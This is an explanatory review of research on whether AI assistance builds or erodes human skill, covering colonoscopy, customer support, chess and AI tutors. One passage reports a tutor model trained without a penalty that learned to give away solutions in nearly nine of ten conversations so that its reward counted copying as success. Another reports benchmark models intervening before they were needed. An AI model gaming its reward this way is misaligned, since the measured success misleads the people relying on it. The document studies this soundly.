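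### When people reject the restrictions

A restriction protects learning only if people accept it. Hou, Lee and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off an AI tutor's limits when given the option. In another study, pupils with an agent that only asked questions did the minimum at first and eventually refused to use it. Students in a third study rated a question-asking tutor as less helpful than direct help, and they learned no more from it.

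These complaints can reflect a real need for help. Students who lack a basic idea can't work it out by answering questions about it, and Maier and colleagues note that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent. Students who give up on a restricted tutor can also turn to an ordinary chatbot, which will usually give them the answer. Reviews of tutoring systems therefore recommend that the last hint give the answer, so that students who are stuck can move on.

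Some learners want limits. In *Towards SocratiCode* (2026), a small four-week study to design a programming tutor, participants preferred hints and several attempts of their own to immediate solutions. One liked being offered the choice between a hint and working alone. The chess players who wanted no tips favored an even stricter limit. But a preference stated in a survey may not last when a problem gets hard, as those players found.

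The table sets out what each feature did in these experiments.

| Feature | Effect on assisted performance | Effect on unassisted performance | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button that reveals the answer at any time, added to automatic alerts | Better at first, but the other group caught up | Less than half the improvement, with a gap weeks later | Fairly strong for chess: randomized and 12 weeks long, but the button changed several things at once |
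| An explaining tutor available from the start, compared with a ten-minute delay | Not measured | Possibly better (0.21 standard deviations) | Weak to moderate: one session, narrowly missed significance |
| Cheaper requests for part of the solution | More requests | Same accuracy, slower answers | Weak: small groups, immediate test |
| Feedback on one's own use of AI | Little change | About 66% correct, compared with 60% | Moderate: large planned experiment, but a borderline result and an immediate test |
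| Fewer points for using more help | Little change | No detectable benefit | Moderate for symbolic points, unknown for money |
| Three correct answers in a row before moving on | More practice and more correct answers | No detectable benefit a week later | Fairly strong: thousands of students |
| AI hints and guided corrections, combined with the three-in-a-row rule | Slower, with better recovery from mistakes | About 3 percentage points higher on one practised topic a week later | Weak: marginal result, among several comparisons |
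| Help that rises after failure and fades after success, given by a language model | As much thinking required as with questions alone, and less frustration | Not tested | None yet for lasting skill |

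## Observations of skill and AI help in everyday use

The experiments with AI assistants mostly lasted a single session and used tasks researchers had chosen. Records from ordinary work cover real tasks and months of use. They also include unplanned tests of how people perform without help, because people sometimes lose access to their AI tool for an hour or a day. But other things at work may change at the same time as the tool, so it can be hard to tell which change mattered.

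### Colonoscopies before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to check the large bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the proportion of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, so the rate is a common measure of a doctor's performance.

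Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period (about three months each) | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
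|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The main result is the difference between the first two rows. The doctors' detection rate without AI was 6 percentage points lower after they had begun using AI on other days (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5 points).

The centres belonged to a randomized trial, but the randomization applies only to the last two rows. Once a centre had the AI system, random assignment by date determined whether it was on or off. The date a centre first got the system was not random, so the first two rows are an ordinary before-and-after comparison, and anything else that changed that winter could have affected it.

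The last two rows differ by 3 points in favour of AI. A simple calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval of roughly −1.5 to 7.5 points, so the difference could be chance. The doctors' rate with AI was lower than their earlier rate without it, which is more puzzling, although that difference was not significant either. The doctors may have come to search so much less carefully that the AI didn't make up for it, or something else may have lowered detection on all days in the second period.

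Several things changed during the study. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that doctors might have found less because they were busier or more tired. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

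The patients also differed between the two periods. More of them were men in the second period, which should have raised detection, but they were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. They could not adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for 37% of patients, or for how long the doctors had spent looking, on which they had no data. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, and unusually high figures tend to drop back by chance.

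The harm to patients is uncertain too. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination, and they found cancer in eight patients, compared with six before. Both are rare enough that a study of this size could easily miss a change.

### Lost skill or changed habits

Osmani also asked whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether they had changed their habits. In stroke research terms, a change of habits would be closer to non-use than to deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when AI was off. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while AI was helping them, and a study of breast X-rays in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

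In a letter published in the same journal under the study's own title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a milder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who trusts the system to spot growths may focus less on spotting them and more on exposing every fold of the bowel or deciding what to remove. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to maintain the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice without it.

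In their reply, the original researchers called their work hypothesis-generating. News reports have sometimes gone further. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) wrote that the study shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities, but also quoted one of the researchers as saying that more studies are needed.

A newer Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

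| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Afterwards their rate fell to 36.3%, still above where it started, but that increase almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the last phase, so they pulled the average down less than before. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed. For both groups, the 95% intervals for the change in odds from the first phase to the last exclude a fall as large as the one in Poland.

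Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken unaided searching only while doctors use it regularly. Or the Polish doctors may have missed mainly small growths, which the Norwegian measure leaves out.

In the Norwegian trial, every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so improvement from ordinary experience could have hidden a loss of skill, especially among the trainees, who were on average about 17 months further on by the last phase. Three of them also did few colonoscopies in that phase, which makes a modest change harder to detect.

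A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at one centre for three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, reports that detection without AI did not decline, and that doctors who started with high detection rates improved. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and the research team included developers of the AI system, but the result is still hard to reconcile with rapid, general deskilling.

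Skills can fade over longer periods. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had relied for more than a decade on automated accounting software that did not use AI. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Customer support when the tool fails

The best evidence that an AI tool can teach people at work comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents, who received an AI assistant at different times. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and the agents decided whether to use them.

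With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The least skilled fifth gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. New agents who had the assistant from the start resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. All of these figures measure assisted performance.

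Software failures occasionally shut down the assistant for a few minutes to a few hours, and many agents had to work without it. To test how the agents performed unassisted, the researchers compared the length of their chats during these outages with the length of their chats before they first had the assistant.

Chats were about 15% to 25% shorter during outages and about 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working. Outages were rare and the estimates are noisy, so this difference doesn't mean that agents did better without help. The timing of the outages is more informative and is consistent with gradual learning. Agents who lost the assistant a month after getting it were not much faster than they had been originally, but those who lost it after three months were.

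Brynjolfsson and colleagues also divided the agents by how often they had followed the assistant's suggestions in their first month. Agents who had frequently followed them became faster during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. A simple theory of slacking would predict the reverse. The result may mean that people learn from advice by trying it, although agents who chose to follow the suggestions may also have been more willing to learn in general.

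The outage evidence is limited because shorter chats are not necessarily better, and the researchers had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) summarizes the study as suggesting that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned. That is plausible, since newer agents gained most while the assistant was working, but the outage results don't test it directly because the researchers split them by how closely agents followed suggestions, not by experience.

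### Why help might teach in one job and not in another

Tsipursky suggests that the effect depends on what people must do with the help. A support agent who edits a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and then handles the next chat, while a student who copies a solution skips the practice the exercise was meant to provide. This would fit the randomized evidence that people who asked an assistant for answers lost skill, but Tsipursky presents it as a hypothesis because no study has varied these conditions separately.

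The content of the help may also matter. A good reply to someone with a payroll problem includes things the agent can use again, such as the question that identifies the fault or a politer way of asking it. A mark on a screen shows a doctor where one growth is but gives much less guidance on how to search the next stretch of bowel. Seeing hundreds of marked growths might still teach a doctor to spot them, and the high detectors in Okumura and colleagues' study may have learned this way.

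How often people work unaided doesn't seem to explain the difference. The support assistant typically made no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats, so agents kept practising alone. But the Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection rate was still lower than before.

Experience explains only part of it. Beginners can learn more from a tool that captures what experts do, and experts have more skill to lose. Yet the less experienced Norwegian doctors did much better with AI and showed no clear gain after it was removed. The most skilled support agents came to follow suggestions as readily as everyone else, even though they gained little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have relied on the assistant too much, because it always offered an adequate reply and writing a better one took effort.

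### What health workers fear

In a US survey, 77% of doctors, 70% of nurses and 68% of patients were concerned about deskilling from over-reliance on AI, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*. The polling company Ipsos questioned 203 doctors and 152 nurses in March 2026 for Wolters Kluwer, which sells information and software to hospitals.

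In a larger survey, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), an even higher share of doctors, 88% of 1,692, said they were concerned about skill loss, though this includes those who were only mildly concerned. Doctors with less than ten years in practice were more concerned. Most doctors who used AI used it for paperwork and summaries, so many were probably thinking more about future uses than about anything they had noticed in their own work.

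These surveys are evidence only of concern. They don't measure skill, and people are bad at judging how much they learn from AI, as the Turkish students were. That concern could still be useful if it makes doctors willing to practise with the AI switched off.

### How soon language models step in

How much people learn from an assistant also depends on what it does without instructions to hold back. When students asked for help in ordinary coursework chats, as an earlier section described, nearly all of a general-purpose model's replies explained or solved the problem. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, tested what models do when they can decide for themselves whether help is needed.

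In their benchmark, INT-Bench, a small language model plays the student and first works through a problem alone, writing out its reasoning. A larger model, the teacher, then sees this reasoning 50 characters at a time, or roughly eight words. After each piece, the teacher can wait for more or step in with a message, but it can step in only once. The student then reads the message and continues from that point. The researchers used 1,500 problems, divided equally among mathematics, finding errors in code, and brain teasers.

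The four teacher models stepped in on 90% of problems, on average after 18% of the student's reasoning. Two of them, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, usually did so within the first 100 characters, when the student has barely restated the problem and has not yet made a mistake. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone.

In another condition, the teachers saw all of the reasoning and learned whether the final answer was right before deciding whether to step in. They stepped in on 54% of problems, but on fewer than 3% of those the student had solved. So the models could leave a successful student alone once they knew about the success, but they didn't wait to find out. In robotics terms, they acted as if they had no error band. Telling them to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

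The early help did improve the student's answers. It turned a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. When the teachers had full information, only 1.2% of their interventions made a right answer wrong. Waiting would therefore make the help more accurate as well as less frequent.

To compare the models with people, the researchers recruited 50 participants online and gave each six brain teasers from a set of 30. Half saw the reasoning piece by piece, as the models had. The table compares these 25 people with the models on the same 30 problems.

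| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the teacher stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Share of the reasoning seen first | 74% | 24% |
| Stepped in when the student would have been right | 37% | 72% |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Messages that almost gave the solution | 29.7% | 45.1% |
| Messages that revealed the key idea | 27.0% | 31.0% |

Models and people differed greatly in timing. They also differed in how much their messages gave away, but by less than the paper's abstract suggests. Models provided complete solutions in about one message in seven, although the abstract describes them as tending to do so. People did so in 5.4% of messages, or about six of 111, so the comparison of full solutions rests on very few cases. Models more clearly tended to narrow a problem so far that little was left to work out.

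People also sometimes just told the student that its reasoning was sound or that it was on the wrong path, which the models almost never did. When people knew that the student had reached the right answer, they still stepped in on 40% of those problems, sometimes to praise it and sometimes to point out a faulty step. Stepping in often therefore does not always mean helping too much.

The benchmark provides little evidence about human learning. The researchers tested whether the student model did better on a related problem after receiving help, and found no reliable gain. But the model doesn't get bored, lose confidence or come to expect help, and it could "learn" only by being shown a record of the earlier problem. The participants were not trained teachers and helped only with brain teasers, so a good tutor might handle algebra differently.

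*DICE* (2026), a paper on AI tutors for mathematics, found a related problem at the end of an exercise. In a simulated lesson, one tutor asked three more guiding questions after the student had given the correct answer. In another case, the tutor accepted a wrong answer. The paper traces such behaviour to training examples from people or models that could see the solution. A tutor trained on these examples learns to respond confidently without having the information that justified that confidence.

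### Study modes and written rules

The main developers now offer separate modes for people who want to learn. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google added Guided Learning to its Gemini app the following month. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for universities in April 2025 and opened it to other Claude users that August. In each mode, the model leads the user through a problem with questions and hints instead of the finished answer it would normally give.

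Users have to choose the mode and can leave it whenever they like, so they face the same temptation as the chess players with their button. In the study of 885 students mentioned earlier, half switched off an AI tutor's limits when they had the option.

There is little controlled evidence on what a study mode adds. The trial in Sierra Leone found a benefit from a Google tutoring system, but it compared the system with ordinary teaching. To isolate the effect of a study mode, researchers would have to compare it with the same model in its normal mode and then test both groups without AI. Bastani and colleagues came closest when they compared GPT Base with GPT Tutor, and they found that GPT Tutor avoided a loss but brought no clear gain.

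Anthropic's published rules for how Claude should behave, the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it, Claude should simply help. The case is different if the person has said that they want to improve their own abilities. This is close to the distinction between the programmer repairing a payment system at midnight and the apprentice.

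OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, uses an example to address learning. A company has set up the model as a mathematics tutor and told it to give hints, but a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. Under the Model Spec, the model should keep guiding the student. This rule protects learning when a school or company has asked for it, but not when a student opens an ordinary chatbot at home.

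Such documents describe what a company wants its models to do, and a model may behave differently. INT-Bench doesn't settle how well these rules work in practice, because Teo and colleagues did not test Claude and their student never said whether it wanted to learn or just wanted the answer. A direct test would be to send a model the same request from two kinds of user, one who needs the result and one who says they are trying to learn, and count how often each gets the full solution.

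## Design rules for AI assistants and the limits of the comparison

The case for assist-as-needed AI is an argument by analogy. People who can rely on a robot to move their arm or leg tend to do less of the work, and they do more when the robot's help fades. AI assistants can also do work that people could do themselves, so perhaps their help should fade too. The argument holds only if people conserve mental effort as they do physical effort, the assistant can measure how much help someone needs, practice at the edge of a person's ability builds skill, and the person wants the skill.

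Assist-as-needed robots changed how hard people worked, but trials with patients had mixed results on recovery, so the robots are not a proven method to copy. Designers of AI assistants can borrow ideas from them, but only experiments with AI can show whether the resulting designs work.

### Testing the four premises

There is good but indirect evidence that people try to save mental effort. When an assistant would give the answer, many students and online participants asked for it, and the chess players asked more often over the weeks. However, physical slacking seems to be largely automatic, while asking a chatbot for an answer is a decision, and often a sensible one. Reasons and feedback may therefore reduce mental slacking more than physical slacking, although mental slacking is also harder to measure.

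Need is hard to measure because people judge their own ability poorly. An assistant that only asks people whether they need help will often get the wrong answer. Tsim and colleagues describe a study of 157 first-year medical students who examined virtual patients, in which 95% to 98% overestimated how well they had done. In another study, with 80 teams, faculty rated diagnostic accuracy at between 23% and 74%, while students' confidence ranged from 71% to 86%.

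Counting a student's errors can mislead too. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system to teach Python to high-school students. The students rarely got a program right on the first try, often because of a slip in syntax, so a standard method that records only right and wrong answers would have estimated that no student learned. The researchers instead had a language model estimate how many serious attempts each student had made and rate the quality of their conversations with a chatbot. The system used both to estimate the student's starting level, ceiling and speed of learning.

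An estimate of how much help a learner needs is useful only if the tutor acts on it. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, examined about 88 studies of AI tutoring. Only 20 explicitly estimated what the learner knew, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose what the tutor did next.

The Python course also provides some of the best evidence that practice at the edge of ability builds skill. Over five months, students at ten high schools in Taipei used the same chatbot, but half got problems matched to their estimated ability and half got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. In an analysis of 770 students, the first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

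Chung and colleagues attribute the gain to greater engagement, so the matched problems may have worked mainly by keeping students practising. The study also varied the difficulty of the problems rather than the amount of help. Withdrawing help makes a task harder but may not teach as much as a well-chosen new problem.

The last premise, that the person wants the skill, is the weakest. The Taipei students had chosen to take an optional course that could strengthen their college applications. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, points out that many were highly motivated and that the system may not work as well for less motivated students. A patient in rehabilitation nearly always wants to use the arm again, but someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet may only want it fixed. Gradually reducing the help would only make the assistant less useful to that person.

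### Where the comparison breaks down

A rehabilitation robot measures the limb's position many times a second and compares it with a planned path, but an essay has no such path. Two good teachers may disagree about whether a paragraph is a mistake, and an odd sentence may be the best one in the piece. An assistant that treated every departure from its own version as an error would push all its users towards the same style, much as a robot works against a patient who has decided to reach for something else. Adak and colleagues warn that research on AI tutors has concentrated on mathematics, programming and similar subjects, where correctness is fairly easy to define, so their conclusions may not apply to open-ended or creative work.

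Therapy also takes place in sessions, where everyone agrees that the goal is recovery and a therapist can see whether the patient is tired or discouraged. An AI user can switch between learning and urgent work within one conversation, and the assistant may have no way of noticing. Users could separate the two by marking some tasks as practice, but they would have to remember to do it.

Finally, an AI user can open another tab to get more help, whereas a patient strapped into a robot can't switch to one that gives more help partway through a reaching movement. The Taipei platform disabled copying and pasting to keep students from using other tools, and students had to complete its homework to earn a government-endorsed certificate. A general-purpose assistant has no such block or requirement. If it limits its help, how much the user gets will depend on which available tool gives the most.

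### Seven rules and how well the evidence supports them

Suppose a trainee accountant uses an AI assistant to reconcile her firm's accounts each week. Under an assist-as-needed design, the assistant first asks which parts she wants to be able to do herself. She wants to learn to find discrepancies but doesn't care about formatting the report, so the assistant always does the formatting.

The assistant asks her to look for the discrepancies first. If she misses one, it names the account where the totals differ and lets her find the entry. The following week, it gives a vaguer hint unless she has done badly. It doesn't comment on a slightly slow method or an unusual layout, since competent accountants vary in both. If the accounts are due in an hour, or if she has tried twice and is stuck, it shows her the answer. Once a month, she does a reconciliation without the assistant.

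| Rule | Best support | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask which skills the user wants to keep | Whether help is too much depends on the goal | No experiment here tested asking | Argument only |
| Judge need from an unaided attempt | Chess players who had to choose a move before seeing the best one learned more than those with an answer button | The button also gave more help | Weak to moderate |
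| Give the smallest useful help | A tutor that gave hints avoided the harm that an ordinary chatbot caused in Turkey | It did not clearly improve exam scores, and it also had better teaching material | Moderate for avoiding harm, weak for gains |
| Reduce help by default | Stroke patients lifted more of their own arm when a robot's help faded | No experiment here tested later skill after an AI assistant faded its help | Fairly strong for physical effort, untested for mental skill |
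| Ignore normal variation | An error band let a robot's help fade to zero in healthy walkers | People can learn to lean on the edge of the band | Weak |
| Restore help when failure is costly or the person is stuck | Drivers with help had fewer collisions in practice | The evidence that struggling patients learn more with more help is not randomized | Moderate for safety, weak for learning |
| Test unaided ability periodically | Scores with help repeatedly overstated what people could do alone | Whether occasional tests also preserve skill is uncertain | Strong as measurement, weak as protection |

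The rule about an unaided attempt should do more than make users wait. In the puzzle study by Wu and colleagues, longer independent work was associated with more improvement, but a fixed delay did not help the economics students. The assistant should therefore ask for a partial answer or a guess, and explain the question if necessary.

The rule about restoring help creates a loophole, because a user who learns that two failures bring the answer can fail twice on purpose. An assistant can narrow the loophole by giving only the step the person is stuck on and leaving the next one to them. Closing it completely would mean denying help to people who really can't continue.

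### A simple controller

A small calculation shows how these rules could work together. Let a be the amount of help, from 0 for none to 1 for a full solution. A value of 0.25 might mean a pointed question, and 0.5 might mean the first half of the solution. After each first attempt, the assistant sets

next a = f × a + max(0, error − 0.2)

and treats any result above 1 as 1. The error runs from 0 for a perfect attempt to 1 for a useless one. The error band covers errors up to 0.2, and f is the assistant's forgetting factor. The user starts with no help and gradually improves.

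| Task | Error on first attempt | Help with f = 0.6 | Help with f = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

By the fifth task, the user hardly needs help. With f at 0.6, the assistant gives about a quarter of a solution, but with f at 0.95 it still gives nine-tenths. At 0.95, the user would need 12 more good attempts before the assistant gave less than half.

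The difference is even larger for someone who stops improving. If the error stays at e, the help settles at (e − 0.2) / (1 − f), up to the limit of 1. For an error of 0.25, only just outside the band, the help settles at 0.125 when f is 0.6 but climbs towards a full solution when f is 0.95.

The table's parameters are invented and both columns use the same errors, so it shows how the rule behaves but not how people learn. Someone who receives nearly complete solutions might improve more slowly, so the rule would keep giving them a lot of help. Or they might stop trying on the first attempt, since a worse attempt brings more help. Chung and colleagues' method of counting only serious attempts could help detect this lack of effort.

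There is also no basis yet for calling 0.6 the right value. In the treadmill experiment, the robot had to withdraw its force faster than the walker relaxed, and the researchers could estimate how fast the walker relaxed. A designer of AI assistants would need a similar estimate of how fast users reduce their mental effort, and that rate may well vary from task to task.

An emergency should bypass the rule. If a mistake would have serious consequences, the assistant can give the full solution without carrying that level of help into the next task. Otherwise, the user would get extra help on several later tasks that she could have done alone.

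### Training a model to care about later ability

A fixed rule works only if the model follows it, but most assistants learn from judgements of how helpful each answer is. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* argues that optimizing for immediate helpfulness may weaken people's abilities in the long run. The obvious alternative is to reward the model for what people can do afterwards without it.

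Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, tried a version of this with simulated students. One language model played the tutor and another the student, and they discussed a mathematics problem. The student then answered the problem several times, and the tutor received

reward = student's success rate − λ × (1 if a judge rejected the conversation, otherwise 0)

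The judges, also language models, checked whether a tutor gave away the answer or failed to guide the student well. Suppose students succeed 90% of the time when one tutor reveals the answer and 50% of the time when another gives hints. With λ at 0, the first tutor earns 0.9 and the second 0.5. With λ at 1, the first earns −0.1 if a judge objects, so training favours the second.

| Tutor | Gain in student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
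|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a tutor without a penalty, it learned to give away the solution in nearly nine out of ten conversations. The student could still see the conversation when it answered, so copying counted as success. The reward therefore measured something closer to assisted performance than to learning. Adding the penalty reduced the problem, but the tutor's behavior then depended on what the judges would accept.

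Testing the student later, with the conversation hidden, wouldn't solve this, because an ordinary language model doesn't learn from a conversation it can no longer see. It would perform just as it had before the conversation. A delayed test needs either real people or a simulated student that learns and forgets as people do.

Rewards based on real people's learning are slow to arrive and hard to interpret. If someone passes a test after a month and 200 exchanges with an assistant, the score doesn't show which exchanges helped. Researchers can score every message instead, but Adak and colleagues point out that a model can learn to earn these frequent rewards without teaching anyone, while delayed results are closer to real learning but noisy. Asking another model to judge the whole record may not work either. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (2026) cites a benchmark on which AI judges became sharply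 less accurate as interactions grew longer.

Training a tutor on simulated students also carries risks if they don't behave like real ones. *StudentSim* describes a chess tutor rewarded according to how much a simulated player's move improved after its advice. The simulator was trained on real players' games, and its individual versions predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 in the same role. Competitive players rated about 90% of the tutor's advice free of misleading errors, compared with 76% before this training and 72% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

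This suggests that an unrealistic student can make training useless or even harmful. However, the best tutor's reward also penalized mistakes about the position on the board, and the GPT-5.4 version had no such penalty. That could explain much of the difference in accuracy. The simulated player also responded to only one piece of advice at a time, so the reward did not account for retention or forgetting.

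*Brainrot* (2026) proposes adding critical thinking to the reward, alongside other aspects of users' well-being. This would at least make skill an explicit aim. But an assistant could probably earn such a reward by ending every complete answer with a thoughtful question, which most users would ignore.

### Training for empowerment

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that uses neither delayed tests nor simulated students. The paper defines empowerment as the influence that a person's actions have on what happens next. A programmer has little influence on the rest of her program when she types a predictable line, but a lot when she chooses between two algorithms. The assistant should therefore write the predictable text and stop when a real choice comes up.

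To train such an assistant, the researchers took existing programs and cut each one at a random point. A language model estimated how likely the text after the cut was, and the assistant learned to produce the longest stretch of it whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The running product is 0.9, 0.72, 0.36 and 0.036, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

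In a test with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained version that could write up to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the untrained one, and its suggestions were roughly half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

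Ellis and colleagues did not test whether people programmed better afterwards without the assistant. Their kind of empowerment could even conflict with learning, because a beginner may need to practise writing the lines that a language model can predict. An assistant that leaves the decisions to an experienced programmer probably protects the skills that matter most, but with a beginner it would have to identify which lines are routine for that person.

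### How small differences in reliance could grow

An assistant's behaviour is only half of the problem, since people also change how much they delegate. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model both sides of this. In their model, s is a person's skill and p is the share of tasks they delegate, both between 0 and 1. A is the AI's skill, D is how quickly unused skill fades, and k is how quickly people change their habits:

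rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − D × p × s]

rate of change of p = k × p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − A)²]

In the first equation, people's skill rises when they do tasks themselves and fades when they delegate them. In the second, the squared terms measure how far the person's and the AI's work fall short of perfect. People delegate more when the AI does better than they do, and less when it does worse. The factors at the front keep s and p between 0 and 1.

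If people always delegated the same share of tasks, their skill would settle at one level wherever it started. With D at 2 and 30% of tasks delegated, that level is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or 0.54. When delegation instead responds to performance, there are two stable end states, full skill with nothing delegated and no skill with everything delegated.

If a person and an AI both have a skill of 0.5, the dividing line between the two outcomes is delegating one-third of tasks. A person who starts by delegating 30% ends up fully skilled, but one who starts at 40% loses the skill entirely. A better AI lowers this line. If the AI's skill, A, is 0.8, the line for the same person is no higher than 11%, so starting at 30% now leads to losing the skill too.

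The model also predicts that people who start out less skilled than the AI will do better with it at first but eventually do worse than if they had never used it. This follows partly from the assumption that anyone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect, while the AI never does. Where an AI is better than its users could ever become, losing the skill need not reduce the quality of the work, as long as the AI is available.

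The extreme end states also depend on the assumption that people learn nothing from delegated work. Huang and Vishnoi consider a version in which people do learn from the AI's output. If this learning is as strong as forgetting, people who delegate everything keep half of the AI's skill. The faster work of customer support agents during outages is a reason to take this version seriously.

Huang and Vishnoi present the model as a guide to what could happen and have not fitted it to real people, so the 30% and 40% figures are not recommendations. The model's main contribution is to show that a gradual process can have a tipping point. It also suggests that independent practice matters most early on, when skill is low and a little delegation is enough to pass that point.

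They propose measuring skill through periodic tests in which people do randomly chosen tasks alone. They also examine a perceived penalty for delegating, such as extra effort or friction. In the example above, a penalty of 0.21 on the scale of the squared terms would make an AI with a skill of 0.8 only as tempting as one with a skill of 0.5, and the dividing line would return to one-third.

### The objection that withholding help is paternalistic

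Adults are entitled to decide what they want to be good at. If a programmer asks for a finished function and the assistant insists on a lesson, it has put its own view of her interests ahead of hers. Giving her less help without telling her would be worse, because she couldn't object to a restriction she didn't know about.

This is a good reason to ask about goals, explain any limits and let people override them, but a weaker reason to give full solutions by default. Every default influences people, and a person's choice in the moment may differ from what they would choose in advance, as the chess players found with their answer button.

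Maier and colleagues suggest exploring ways for people to adjust their own use of help. They note that this is difficult because someone trying to build a skill has to judge whether the help leaves enough practice. An assistant could make that easier to judge by showing people their results on occasional unaided tests. People could then set limits before they start work, when asking for the answer is less tempting, and take an extra step to override them when they need to.

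Schools are a different case, because a teacher may reasonably set limits that a student dislikes. An employer training people for dangerous work may do the same. The school or employer is responsible for the outcome and can explain the reason for the limits, while a company that sells a general-purpose assistant knows much less about what its users need.

### Skills worth keeping, including the ability to check

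Some skills will stop being worth practicing, the way long division has for most people. A person who keeps up every old skill has less time to learn new ones. Srivastava and colleagues give two reasons why human skill still matters in tasks people share with machines. In rehabilitation and sport, the skill is itself the goal. In flying and driving, a person may have to take over when the automation fails.

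A third reason applies to much office and medical work, where people are still responsible for checking what an AI produces. Tsim and colleagues cite research in which, as people relied more on AI, they became worse at detecting its errors but no less confident. In another study, medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than expected with no explanation.

Suppose an AI system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 cases. A doctor who catches eight of them lets five fewer through than one who catches three. If the system improves to one mistake in 1,000 cases, a doctor's skill prevents less harm overall. But she also gets less practice at spotting mistakes, and one missed cancer may still matter a great deal. How much skill to maintain therefore depends on how many errors remain, how serious they are and whether anything else would catch them.

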